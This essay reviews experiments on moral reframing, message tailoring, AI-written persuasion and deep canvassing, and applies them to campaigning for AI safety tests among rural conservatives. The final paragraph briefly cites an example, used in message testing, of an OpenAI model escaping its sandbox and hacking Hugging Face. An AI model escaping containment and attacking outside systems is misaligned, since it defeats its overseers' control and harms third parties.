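Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?*, tested appeals to loyalty, authority and purity separately. They preregistered the study, publishing their plan before collecting the data so that they couldn't pick whichever analysis gave the best result. They randomly assigned 705 American adults to read either a plain request to protect the environment or a version that added an appeal to one of the three values. The loyalty version, for example, called protecting nature "a sign of loyalty to our country".

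Everyone then said how likely they were to do ten things, such as composting and using reusable bags. Among people who read the plain message, these intentions were 0.15 points lower for each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point scale. If the technique worked, the moral messages should have made this gap smaller. The loyalty message reduced it by 0.03 points, while the authority and purity messages increased it by 0.06 and 0.03. All three changes were small enough to be chance. The messages also did not close the political gap in willingness to receive more information about protecting the environment.

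The study's confidence intervals are wide enough that the loyalty message could have removed nearly all of the gap, the purity message about half and the authority message about a third. Only 30 per cent of participants were conservative, which leaves around 54 conservatives in each group. The messages were also much shorter than Feinberg and Willer's articles, and the plain message mentioned "the places we live in", which might itself appeal to loyalty.

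Kim and colleagues suggest that appealing to a single value may not be enough, since several of the earlier successes combined loyalty, authority and purity in one message. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (Wolsko and colleagues, 2016) tested one such message, a patriotic appeal that urged people to "take pride in the American tradition of performing one's civic duty" by looking after the land. In the original experiments, the appeal narrowed the divide between liberals and conservatives on climate change and conservation.

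This explanation now looks doubtful. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, repeated the work on the patriotic appeal in two preregistered studies. Appeals to conservative values did not narrow the divide in environmental attitudes or intentions in either study. Kim and colleagues also mention an unpublished 2018 attempt by Crawford that failed to replicate the key findings of one of the original experiments.

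A third preregistered experiment, *Green and Good?* (2025), measured each person's moral values instead of inferring them from politics. Its 715 American participants saw climate messages based on the five moral foundations. Matching a message to a person's values did not increase their support for climate policy or make them rate the message as more effective. But people did rate a message as less effective when it clashed with their values.

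That last result is about how persuaded people said they were, so it doesn't show that mismatched messages changed anyone's views for the worse. Still, it gives advocates a reason to be careful about appealing to purity when they don't know their audience.

There have been successes too. In a Turkish study by Çavdar, a purity message reduced the political divide on the environment. *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (The Stanford Daily, 2026) reports that a purity appeal moved Republicans to take financial action in one large comparison of climate messages. In a preregistered, nationally representative study that Feinberg and Willer describe, conservatives and moderates were more supportive of an economically progressive candidate who spoke of patriotism and tradition. So moral reframing can work, but the early experiments probably exaggerated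 its effect, as small studies often do when the published results are barely significant. The true effect probably varies with the subject and the message in ways that nobody can yet predict.

### Asking instead of guessing

The best defence of the technique is that researchers have been appealing to the wrong values. In a June preprint, *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) report three experiments on climate messages with 3,455 people. Two were preregistered and used politically balanced samples matched to the census. Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top moral value, care and compassion.

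Messages matched to each person's top value modestly increased climate concern, support for policies and similar outcomes across the political spectrum, but messages based on a wrong guess about that value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

If this is right, a researcher who sends every conservative a purity message is using a value that few of them put first. Some will like the message and others will be put off, so the average effect could easily be near zero. The explanation is also compatible with moral foundations theory, since conservatives can value purity more than liberals do and still value compassion more than purity.

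*Green and Good?* counts against this defence, because it also used people's own values and found no benefit from matching. The two results may not conflict, though. *Green and Good?* tested five messages on 715 people, so at most about 143 people saw each one, and the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Reinero and colleagues had far more participants, but their paper is new, other researchers haven't yet tried to repeat the study, and promising results in this field have often failed to hold up.

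Even if Reinero and colleagues are right, a campaigner who can't measure each listener's values may choose a message that lowers support. In an invented example, a message raises support for safety tests by 2 points when it appeals to the listener's top value and lowers it by 2 points otherwise. Of the conservatives on her mailing list, 60 per cent put care first and 10 per cent put purity first. Sending them all the care message would raise their average support by 0.4 points, while sending them all the purity message would lower it by 1.6 points.

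So care is her best guess for both conservatives and liberals, and she no longer has a reason to write separate versions. The care message also does only slightly better than no message, and if only half of the conservatives put care first, the gains and losses cancel out.

Buying data about her audience might not help much. A campaign can find out that the farmer is a registered Republican, but Reinero and colleagues warn against guessing people's values from their politics. His church attendance might be a better clue, though many devout people would say that compassion comes first.

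A persuader can learn a listener's values by asking. An online campaign could put one question about values before its message, though it would lose people who don't want to answer questions. Asking is easier in person. Feinberg and Willer describe a field experiment by Kalla, Levine and Broockman in which canvassers defended abortion rights on the doorstep. The canvassers' appeals worked when they used a value that the resident had mentioned earlier in the conversation. This method isn't possible with a leaflet or a radio advertisement, because nobody can ask first.

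The finding about compassion is partly reassuring for AI safety researchers. If conservatives also put compassion first, the researchers' likely instinct to write about preventing suffering may work better than an awkward attempt at patriotism. They would still have to think about whose suffering they describe. The farmer may feel a great deal for a grandchild who falls for a cruel chatbot and very little for the billions of people who might live in future centuries, so an appeal to compassion can still fail to move him. Reinero and colleagues' summary doesn't address that difference.

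### Moral arguments and compromise

The evidence closest to AI comes from experiments on whether moral arguments have side effects. In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) wrote messages against two new technologies. Their first experiment, with 2,151 Americans, was about crime surveillance technology. The second and third, with 1,590 and 1,015 people, were about algorithms that help companies decide whom to hire.

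Some participants read a moral argument, for example that hiring algorithms are biased and harmful. Others read a practical one, that the technology is expensive and inefficient. A control group read only a neutral description. The moral arguments in all three experiments appealed to harm, fairness or liberty. The researchers didn't match these arguments to conservatives or liberals, so the experiments test moral arguments in general rather than moral reframing.

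Both kinds of argument worked, and about equally well. In the first two experiments, each increased opposition by a little over 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary) compared with the control group. In the third, the moral argument increased opposition by 0.78 and the practical one by 0.67. These are large effects for short messages, perhaps because few people had firm views on hiring algorithms. The messages also included a factual example of what could go wrong, so some of the effect probably came from new information.

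After reading a moral argument, people were also more likely to say that their opinion was connected to their beliefs about right and wrong. After reading a practical argument, they were slightly less likely to say so, although in the first experiment this fall was small enough to be due to chance.

In the third experiment, Kodapanakkal and colleagues also measured willingness to compromise. They described two candidates for mayor who both agreed with the participant about hiring algorithms. One would make concessions on the issue in return for gains elsewhere, and the other would vote against any proposal that didn't fully support the participant's position. People who had read the moral argument supported the uncompromising candidate more than those who had read the practical argument or the neutral description did.

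The participants then played a game for real money. The researchers told each participant that they would be paired with someone who held the opposite opinion. Each player chose one of six policies, which ranged from full use of the algorithm to none, and the two players reached a deal only if they chose the same one. People who had read the moral argument offered their opponents less than the control group did, but the difference was small (0.16 standard deviations). People who had read the practical argument fell in between.

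An advocate might not mind if her supporters become slightly less willing to compromise, because people with strong moral convictions are more likely to take part in politics, and she may need supporters who will turn up to meetings. But a law on safety tests would have to get through a legislature, where somebody will propose exempting smaller companies or delaying the start date. If her supporters regard any concession as a betrayal, she may end up with no law.

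The purity version of her request might be the riskiest in this respect. In the hiring experiments, the moral argument made people feel more disgust, and those who felt more of it held their opinions with more moral conviction. Purity appeals seem to rely on disgust even more, since Feinberg and Willer found that disgust helped explain why conservatives responded to the message that presented pollution as filth. Nobody seems to have tested whether purity appeals make people less willing to compromise than other moral arguments do.

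The participants in these experiments were 32 to 35 years old on average, so the results may not apply to a retired farmer. Still, the results suggest that the advocate should try a version of her request without a moral appeal. She could tell him that inspecting a machine before it leaves the factory costs less than recalling it later, which he probably already knows from owning a tractor.

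## Does a message made for one group beat the best message for everyone?

A tailored message can beat the best general one, but usually not by much. In three British experiments with almost 77,000 people, giving a chatbot personal information about the people it was arguing with made it less than half a point more persuasive on a 100-point scale. An American study of video advertisements found a far bigger advantage, though the researchers had first tested the advertisements on more than 23,000 people. Sending tailored messages to the wrong people can also cancel out the gain. Nearly all of this research is about subjects other than AI, such as climate change and immigration, and it includes very little on older rural people.

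### Two plans for the same audience

Suppose the advocate has two messages about safety tests, and older rural people make up 30 per cent of her audience. Message A moves them by 2 points and everyone else by 4. Message B moves both groups by 3. She can send everyone the same message, or send each group the one that moves it more.

| Plan | Older rural people (30%) | Everyone else (70%) | Average effect |
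|---|---|---|---|
| A to everyone | +2 | +4 | +3.4 |
| B to everyone | +3 | +3 | +3.0 |
| B to older rural people, A to everyone else | +3 | +4 | +3.7 |

The gain from tailoring is the average effect when each group gets its own best message, minus the average effect of sending everyone the single best message. Here it is 3.7 minus 3.4, or 0.3 points. The comparison is with message A because she would never send B to everyone when A does better. Comparing with B would give 0.7 points.

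Message B is the right one for older rural people even though its matching effect is zero.

The size of the group limits the gain. Tailoring adds one point among 30 per cent of the audience, which raises the overall average by 0.3. If older rural people were 5 per cent of a national audience, the same one-point gain would add only 0.05. An advocate who needs only their support, perhaps because they elect the county board she is lobbying, can count the full point, but then she has a single audience and just needs the best message for it.

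She will also send some people the wrong message. If 20 per cent of each group gets the message meant for the other, the average effect is 2.8 points among older rural people and 3.8 among everyone else, or 3.5 overall. The gain over sending A to everyone falls to 0.1 points. At 30 per cent the gain disappears, and above that tailoring does worse.

### Why small groups seem to need their own message

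The advocate in the example knows exactly how well each message works, but in practice she has to estimate it. Choosing the message with the highest estimate separately in each small group makes tailoring look better than it is.

Suppose she tests ten messages that each raise support by 3 points in every group, and about 100 older rural people see each one. With so few people, chance will typically move the measured support for safety tests about 5 points up or down for each message. On average, the luckiest of the ten will come out nearly 8 points too high, so it will seem to raise support by about 11 points. Nine times out of ten, a different message will win among everyone else. She will conclude that older rural people need their own message and that it works very well, even though tailoring gains nothing.

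With 1,000 people per message, the exaggeration would shrink to about 2.4 points, which is still most of a typical effect. The best protection is to test the winning message again on new people, because any luck in the first test won't affect the second.

In a randomised field experiment, Goldberg and colleagues ran online advertisements that linked climate change to subjects they expected Republicans to care about, such as faith, security and immigration. The advertisements raised by 7 percentage points the share of Republicans who believed that climate change was happening, and had smaller effects on other people. *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire* (Harinen, Filipowicz and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the data from about 1,600 participants, using 11 personal characteristics to predict who would respond well or badly. It reports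 that the advertisements lowered belief by 45 points in the tenth of people with the worst predicted response and raised it by 64 points in the tenth with the best.

These figures are hard to believe, and the method probably inflated them. Harinen and colleagues built each dataset by drawing 1,600 people at random from the original sample, with repeats allowed, and only then set aside a fifth of the draws to test their predictions. The same person could therefore appear in both the training and test data, and on average over half of the people in each test would have done so. Each tenth of a test set also contained only 32 people.

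A simpler analysis in the same paper implies that the advertisements raised belief by about 23 points among people aged 18 to 24, lowered it by about 8 among those aged 55 to 64, and raised it by about 7 among those 65 and over. Chance seems a likelier explanation for this pattern than anything that happens to people at 65, so the estimates are a weak reason to show the advertisements to people 65 and over but not to those slightly younger.

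### Climate messages for Republicans and Democrats

Climate researchers have probably tested tailoring more than anyone else, because American opinion on climate change divides sharply by party. Rode, Dent and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States*, combined 76 experiments with about 76,000 participants. On average, the messages and other interventions shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations. That is roughly 3 or 4 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly.

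The experiments included appeals to national security, the economy and religion, which researchers have often recommended for conservatives. Neither political affiliation nor the type of intervention made a statistically significant difference to the effect, although Rode and colleagues had expected conservatives to respond less than liberals to most interventions.

This doesn't quite settle whether tailoring helps. Suppose an economic message moves conservatives by 4 points and liberals by 2, while a message about scientific evidence moves conservatives by 2 and liberals by 4. In an audience split evenly between the two groups, each message has an average effect of 3 points. Each group also moves by an average of 3 points across the two messages. A researcher who compared only the message averages and the group averages would therefore find no difference. But giving each group its own best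 message would raise the average effect to 4 points. To detect this gain, researchers have to measure each message's effect in each group, preferably within one large experiment.

Jan Voelkel, Robb Willer and colleagues compared ten of the most-cited strategies for talking about climate change in a megastudy, an experiment that tests many messages on the same outcomes. According to the Stanford Woods Institute's *How to talk about climate change across political divides*, several of the messages shifted attitudes among both Democrats and Republicans. The most effective message for convincing people that the world had warmed was a statement that scientists agree humans are changing the climate. Even this moved beliefs by only a few percentage points, and no message made people more likely to say they would donate to environmental organisations.

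If the same messages work on both parties, an advocate has little to gain from writing separate ones. But another megastudy offers more support for tailoring. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 interventions on 31,324 Americans and measured whether people would take up several kinds of climate advocacy. The most consistently effective intervention described successful climate campaigns and told people that taking part would make them happier. It increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points and also worked best for Democrats.

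An appeal to purity was also among the most effective, and it worked even among Republicans. According to The Stanford Daily, it moved them to take financial action. People were told that warming was tainting America's "sacred natural monuments", then asked to write about whether the country's natural world should stay pure. The writing and the patriotism may both have contributed, so the result doesn't show that purity alone caused the effect. It also fits poorly with the smaller experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which a short purity message failed to narrow the political divide.

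A campaigner choosing between the two appeals needs to know whether the purity appeal works better on Republicans than the appeal about successful campaigns does. Even an experiment this large can't measure that difference very precisely. If participants were split evenly between the interventions and a control group, and 40 per cent were Republicans, about 700 Republicans would have received each intervention. The margin of error on the difference between two interventions would be about 5 points for a yes-or-no outcome. The purity appeal also did well in the sample as a whole, so an advocate could reasonably send it to everyone.

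The results of the two megastudies seem to conflict on donations, since Voelkel and colleagues found no increase in willingness to donate. The studies used different messages and had participants do different things, and either difference could explain the conflict. An appeal that does best in one study may therefore not raise funds in another.

Rode and colleagues report two other results that should worry an advocate who wants a law on safety tests. The interventions had less effect on support for climate policies than on belief in climate change, and messages that promoted doubt about climate change had larger effects than messages that promoted belief. If the same is true of AI, opponents of regulation may have an easier job than she does. Participants in most message experiments also hear only one side, while the farmer may hear her argument on the radio in the morning and Greg Gutfeld's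 on television that night.

### Choosing advertisements by testing them

The best evidence for tailoring comes from Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023), who tested advertisements the way a well-funded campaign might. They ran experiments on two policies, an immigration bill called the U.S. Citizenship Act and a universal basic income. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they first showed video advertisements to more than 23,000 people and measured how each one affected support for the policy. They then used the results to predict which advertisement would work best on which kind of person.

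Next, they tested the strategies on over 5,000 participants. Some people saw the advertisement that had done best overall, some saw one chosen at random, and some saw the one predicted to suit them. A control group saw only basic information about the policy. An advertisement that had done well in the first round by luck would have lost its advantage in this second round.

Targeting on a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70 per cent more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. That is a percentage of a small effect, so if the best single advertisement raised support by 3 points, the targeted ones would raise it by about 5. The advantage differed a lot between the two policies and was smaller in another experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

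Tappin and colleagues found that targeting people on up to four characteristics, including age, ideology and moral values, worked no better than targeting them on one. A campaign that knows a farmer's party may therefore gain little by also learning his age and what he thinks of tradition. David Rand, one of the researchers, concluded that targeting is often a good idea but is "clearly not mind control".

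### Letting a language model do the tailoring

Few advocates can afford to test advertisements on 23,000 people. A cheaper method is to have a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, write a different message for each reader, which takes seconds. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested this with GPT-4 on 8,587 people. They gave the model up to nine facts about each person's politics and background and had it write that person a message on one of four issues.

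Other participants read a general message that GPT-4 wrote without personal data, and still others read a message tailored to traits they didn't have. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion compared with a control group.

| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to the wrong traits | General message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
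| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

On average, the general message did slightly better than the tailored one, though the difference could be due to chance. The general message did clearly better on China and NATO. Messages that used all nine facts worked no better than messages that used one.

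Hackenburg and Margetts offer several explanations. The strongest arguments about an issue may not depend on who is reading them. GPT-4 may also have misunderstood what particular groups believe, or it may have treated everyone in a group as its most typical member and produced messages that readers found stereotyped. A researcher in San Francisco writing for "rural conservatives" could easily stereotype her readers too. She might fill her message with references to farming and religion and leave out the argument that would have persuaded them.

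The tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 and over significantly more than they persuaded younger people. But this result compares age groups, so it doesn't show that tailored messages beat the general message among older readers. The researchers found no differences by gender, education, party, political engagement or religion, and making six comparisons raises the odds that one difference will appear by chance. Their sample also leaned liberal, so it may not represent older conservatives well.

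GPT-4 is also an old model now. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts stress that they never claimed personalisation doesn't work and that they expected later models or different methods to do better.

The following year, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found a small benefit from personalisation. The researchers had 19 language models argue with British adults about 707 political issues. In some conversations they told the model what the person thought about the issue and why, and in others they used personal data to train the model or to choose its replies. On average, these methods made the models 0.43 points more persuasive (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No single method added more than 1 point.

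These were conversations, so even a model without personal data could respond to what the other person typed. The 0.43 points are therefore the additional benefit of having personal data.

The kind of argument the models made mattered much more than personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight instructions. Telling the model simply to be as persuasive as possible produced an average shift of 8.3 points. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the shift to 10.6, a gain about five times as large as that from personalisation. Telling it to use moral reframing produced a smaller shift than the simple instruction.

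However, the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. An advocate who copies the approach would have to check her facts, which might make her message less persuasive.

Another American experiment, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that a single generic message did about as well as messages written for each person. The AI-written messages changed attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points.

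### Matching messages to personality

Researchers who match messages to personality report more success. In the four studies in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, people found political advertisements slightly more persuasive when the style suited their personality. The researchers estimate that improving the match from typical to perfect would win over an extra 2,490 of every 100,000 people who saw the advertisements, which could matter in a close election. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that such advertisements remained more persuasive even when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

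But the estimate of 2,490 people is based on how persuasive participants said the advertisements were, not on whether their opinions changed. It also compares well-matched advertisements with less well-matched ones. Measuring the gain from tailoring would require comparing well-matched advertisements with the best single advertisement a campaign could send to everyone.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the research, describes the evidence on personalisation as mixed. In several studies it mentions, a strong general message written by AI did nearly as well as a personalised one.

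### When the wrong person gets the message

In the example with messages A and B, someone who gets the wrong message still moves in the right direction, but by a point less. Real people may react worse than that. Hersh and Schaffner (2011), in *When Pandering is Not Persuasive*, told 2,500 Americans about Williams, a fictional candidate for Congress. They randomly varied his party and whether he promised to "work hard on behalf of" the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives. People then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to vote for him.

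Most Americans consider themselves middle class, so the promise to the middle class served as the message for everyone. It earned Williams an average rating near 50, whichever party he belonged to. Most of the narrower promises earned him about 30, because people outside the group rated him lower.

The groups Williams targeted rarely favoured him for it. Union members and Latinos didn't clearly prefer the promises aimed at them, but each group made up only about 7 per cent of the sample, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large preference. Born-again Christians were the exception, rating a Republican Williams over 20 points higher when he promised to work for religious conservatives than when he promised to work for the middle class. The same promise didn't raise their ratings of a Democratic Williams.

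The paper's estimates show how accurately a campaign would need to target its message. Compared with the middle-class promise, the Republican's promise to religious conservatives gained him about 23 points among born-again Christians and cost him about 30 among everyone else. He would gain overall only if at least 57 per cent of his audience were born-again Christians. They made up 32 per cent of the whole sample, so he could safely make the promise in an evangelical church but not on local television.

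In *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (2013), the same researchers report similar results from several experiments. Voters rarely preferred targeted appeals to general ones, and those who received an appeal meant for another group penalised the candidate enough to cancel out the benefit of targeting.

Promising to work for a particular group is an unusually risky kind of tailoring, because it implies that other people will come second. An advocate who talks to the farmer about scams makes no such promise. If her leaflet reaches a graduate student by mistake, he may find it dull, but he has no reason to feel left out. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, messages tailored to the wrong traits still moved opinion by about 3 points on average. A leaflet that urged Christians, as Christians, to demand safety tests would be closer to Williams's promise. Reinero and colleagues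 found that appeals to the wrong moral value backfired among moderates and conservatives, which suggests that value-based messages carry some of the same risk.

Advocates also can't count on a message reaching only its intended audience. The Dossier, for example, presented the separate religious programmes that the Future of Life Institute funds to its own readers as evidence of manipulation.

### When tailoring is worth the trouble

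The studies disagree less than they seem to, because they chose messages in different ways. Tappin and colleagues created a range of advertisements, measured how people responded and chose among them. Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 a list of traits and had it guess what would appeal to someone with those traits. Guessing is harder, and a writer who changes a good argument to fit a stereotype may weaken it. Similarly, in research on moral values, messages worked better when researchers asked people about their values than when they guessed.

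The parties are more likely to need different messages on immigration, where they want different things, than on AI, which worries them about equally. Conservatives and liberals also responded similarly in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, so advocates may gain very little by tailoring arguments about AI to each party.

Groups can respond differently to a set of messages and still be most persuaded by the same one. Optimists and pessimists about AI reacted differently to the statements in that experiment, but the pessimistic statement raised support for intervention the most overall. An advocate of regulation would do best to use it for everyone, unless some group responded better to another statement.

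A reasonable guess for AI, then, is that tailoring would add between 0 and 1 point to a message that already moves people by 3 or 4. It might add more if an advocate had the money to test many messages on thousands of people. Choosing a better message for everyone could easily add more than tailoring. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that people are bad at setting aside their own reaction to an advertisement when judging how it will affect people unlike them. If so, an urban advocate who trusts her own taste may pick a message that is mediocre for the farmer and for everyone else.

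Finding out whether older rural people have a different best message would be very expensive. To measure the difference between two messages to within 1 point, researchers would have to show each one to about 19,000 older rural people. Recording opinions beforehand would reduce that number, but not to the size of an ordinary survey. Checking that the best general message doesn't fail badly with this group would be much cheaper. About 530 people from the group per message would be enough to measure the difference between it and an alternative to within 6 points.

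## How much do the messenger and the form of the conversation matter?

Using a speaker from the listener's own group probably helps less than campaigners tend to assume. Across 43 studies, religious messages and endorsements moved political opinions by about 1 percentage point on average, and religious people responded no more than anyone else. Personal conversations can change minds for months, but the effects are small and most of the evidence is about prejudice. In text chats with strangers, chatbots are now more persuasive than professional canvassers, although most of the effect wears off. Hardly any of these experiments were about AI risk, and researchers know very little about how older rural people would respond.

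### Trust and persuasion

Suppose the farmer's pastor and a machine learning researcher each ask him, in the same words, to support independent safety tests. He may well trust the pastor more, and a survey could measure that. Researchers would have to choose the speaker at random and keep the words the same to learn whether the pastor is also more likely to persuade him. They would have to vary the format but keep the speaker and argument the same to learn whether ten minutes of conversation would persuade him more than a leaflet.

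The answers could easily differ. The farmer may trust his pastor about marriage and faith but doubt that the pastor knows much about computers. He may also already agree with the pastor about most things, which leaves little to change. An outsider can be believable for other reasons, as when an AI executive warns about his own products.

In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, it made almost no difference whether claims about AI's energy use came from scientists or from the news. So advocates may not need to find someone other than scientists to talk to Republicans about AI, even though the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey found that Republicans and Democrats differ in how much they trust scientists.

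The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* highlights that voters agreed more with quotations from Pope Leo XIV than with quotations from Marc Andreessen. But the voters rated the quotations without being told who said them, so this isn't evidence that a pope makes a better messenger than an investor.

### Religious messages and endorsements

Sarkar and Coppock (2026) reviewed the evidence on religious messengers in *The Effects of Religious Messages and Endorsements on Political Attitudes*. They obtained the original data from 43 studies reported in 26 papers and analysed them all in the same way. The studies covered subjects such as immigration, climate change, foreign aid and same-sex marriage, and nearly all the messages were Christian or Muslim. Almost a third of the review's estimates did not appear in the original papers, so the review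 is less likely to be distorted by researchers reporting only their most striking results.

The table shows the average effects in points on a 100-point scale.

| Comparison | Number of estimates | Average effect | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious message against no message or an unrelated one | 36 | +1.1 | ±1.6 |
| Religious message against a similar secular message | 14 | +0.9 | ±2.0 |
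| Endorsement by a religious leader against no religious endorsement | 8 | +1.0 | ±2.5 |

All three averages could be due to chance. The second row comes closest to testing whether religion itself persuades, because it compares, for example, a biblical appeal for charity with an appeal to common humanity.

Results varied widely around the averages. Individual estimates of the effect of a religious message ranged from −14 to +31 points, and some of the best results came from single studies in Egypt, Nigeria and India. A particular sermon might therefore work very well, but Sarkar and Coppock couldn't find a general rule for predicting which one.

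Religious listeners showed no sign of a matching effect. Messages and endorsements moved both members of the religion and other people by about 1 point. The devout responded much like the less devout, with a clear difference in only one of 44 comparisons. This may be because many people who aren't religious also think of clergy as decent and trustworthy. If a pastor supports a law, religious and nonreligious people alike may take that as a sign that the law is reasonable.

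So there is no good reason to expect Joe Allen's talk of false gods to move churchgoers more than a secular version of the same argument, though nobody seems to have tested his version. Joseph Hutchinson's sermon in South Carolina is harder to judge, because a congregation that has known its pastor for years may respond quite differently from people who read a religious leader's opinion in a survey. With only eight estimates for endorsements, the true average effect could also be 3 points, as large as that of many successful messages.

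### Conservatives talking to conservatives about the climate

The field experiment by Goldberg and colleagues used four speakers whom Republicans might recognise as their own: a retired Air Force general, a former Republican congressman, the Republican president of a centrist think tank and an evangelical Christian academic. According to The Journalist's Resource, the researchers randomly chose zip codes in two politically mixed congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta. For a month in 2019, they showed people there online videos of the speakers, about seven per person on average. Afterwards they surveyed 800 people who had received the videos and 800 who hadn't.

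The videos raised the share of Republicans who believed that global warming was happening by 7 points. They also raised the share who said that humans caused it (29 per cent, against 19) and that it would harm future generations (41 against 25). Democrats moved almost as much on the first two beliefs, by 6 and 9 points, even though most of them already held those beliefs. With about 270 Republicans in each group, the margin of error on these differences is roughly 8 points, and probably more because the researchers randomised whole zip codes. The 7-point difference could therefore be due to chance, but the 16-point difference on harm to future generations is hard to explain that way.

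The experiment can't show how much the speakers contributed, because nobody saw a liberal or a stranger present the same facts. The speakers also chose themes that suited them, such as the general's theme of military bases affected by rising seas. Republicans may have responded to him, to the military theme or to learning something new.

There are other reasons not to assume the farmer would respond the same way. Both districts were near large cities. According to Grist, the campaign used software to target conservatives in the middle of the range of opinion on climate change, so it wasn't aimed at firm sceptics. The researchers also didn't measure how long the effects lasted.

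None of the four speakers was a farmer or a local official, and nobody seems to have run a comparable test with such people talking about AI. An advocate could easily do so by filming a farmer, a county commissioner and a researcher reading the same script about safety tests, then showing each viewer one of the videos at random.

### How deep canvassing works

Deep canvassing is a long, non-judgmental doorstep conversation in which canvasser and voter exchange personal experiences. As Kalla and Broockman (2019) describe it in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, a canvasser knocks unannounced, asks what the voter thinks about a policy and what considerations the voter sees on each side, and listens without criticising the answers. She then tells a story about someone the policy affects, or invites the voter to tell one of his own. She can also make ordinary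 arguments.

The reasoning is that people resist changing their minds because it means admitting they were wrong. They also tend to answer an argument with a counterargument. If a canvasser says that immigrants are a small share of the population, the voter can reply that they will still compete for jobs. A story is harder to argue with, and voters who don't feel judged have less need to defend their views.

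An early trial by the same researchers, published in 2016, involved 501 people in South Florida. Canvassers told stories about transgender people and asked voters about times they had been judged for being different. The conversations reduced prejudice and the effect lasted, but it was unclear which part of the conversations caused it.

Kalla and Broockman therefore ran three more experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven places. In the first, on unauthorised immigrants, conversations with arguments alone had no detectable effect. When the conversations also included an exchange of stories, they reduced hostile attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, or roughly 3 percentage points, and the effect lasted at least four months. In the second, the effect on attitudes towards transgender people was the same size. In the third, canvassers telephoned people instead of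 visiting them, and the effect was about half as large.

An effect of 0.08 is no larger than the average for the climate messages that Rode and colleagues reviewed. Deep canvassing stands out because its effect lasts for months on subjects where people have strong opinions. In *Hear This*, Monbiot (2026) argues that "radical listening" could transform politics, and contrasts it with ordinary campaigning, which earlier research by Kalla and Broockman found to have about zero effect in American general elections. But that research measured which candidate people vote for, which is harder to change than an opinion on a single issue. A 3-point effect is also unlikely to transform politics.

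Canvassing also takes a lot of work. The canvassers in the three experiments spoke with an average of about 30 voters each. In an invented example, a canvasser costs $30 an hour and completes two conversations in that time. If the conversations raise support by 3 percentage points, each additional supporter costs $500. If farmhouses are a mile apart and she completes only one conversation an hour, that rises to $1,000. Telephoning would avoid the driving, but the effect might be smaller.

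### Stories, listening and the need for a conversation

Later research casts doubt on whether the listening helps to persuade people. In *Listen for a change?*, trained canvassers held video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The researchers randomly varied whether the canvasser told a story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened in the attentive, non-judgmental way that deep canvassing recommends. The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and both effects were still present five weeks later.

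Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and think harder about what they heard, but the story was just as persuasive without it. In this very direct test, a more likeable speaker was not more persuasive.

*Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) presents evidence that favours "perspective-getting", which means hearing about the experiences of someone in the group concerned.

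If the story accounts for most of the persuasion, it may not need a conversation around it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of persuading Americans to support letting undocumented students pay the lower tuition charged to state residents. Some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher talking about undocumented students who had excelled but couldn't afford college, and others discussed the policy with a chatbot. Support rose by about 13 points either way, and on a broader measure of opinion, a little over half of each effect remained after five weeks.

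This counts against the idea that a conversation always works better than a message. The test is imperfect because the speaker changed along with the format. A human canvasser who told the teacher's story and then discussed it might have done better than either.

### Would the same methods work for AI?

Prejudice and AI are very different subjects. Deep canvassing is designed for people who have something to defend, while the farmer may have no settled opinion of AI and so could change his mind without embarrassment. Ordinary information might therefore be enough, as it seems to have been in Kodapanakkal and colleagues' experiments, where short messages had large effects on opinions about hiring algorithms.

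A second difficulty is that hardly anyone has a personal story about AI escaping human control. A canvasser whose mother lost her savings to a cloned voice can tell that story when discussing AI scams, and the farmer might answer with one about a manufacturer who sold him a dangerous machine. To discuss loss of control, the canvasser could use an example that Engagious included in its dial tests, in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox" (a closed test environment) and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, but the farmer may find it hard to sympathise with a technology company.

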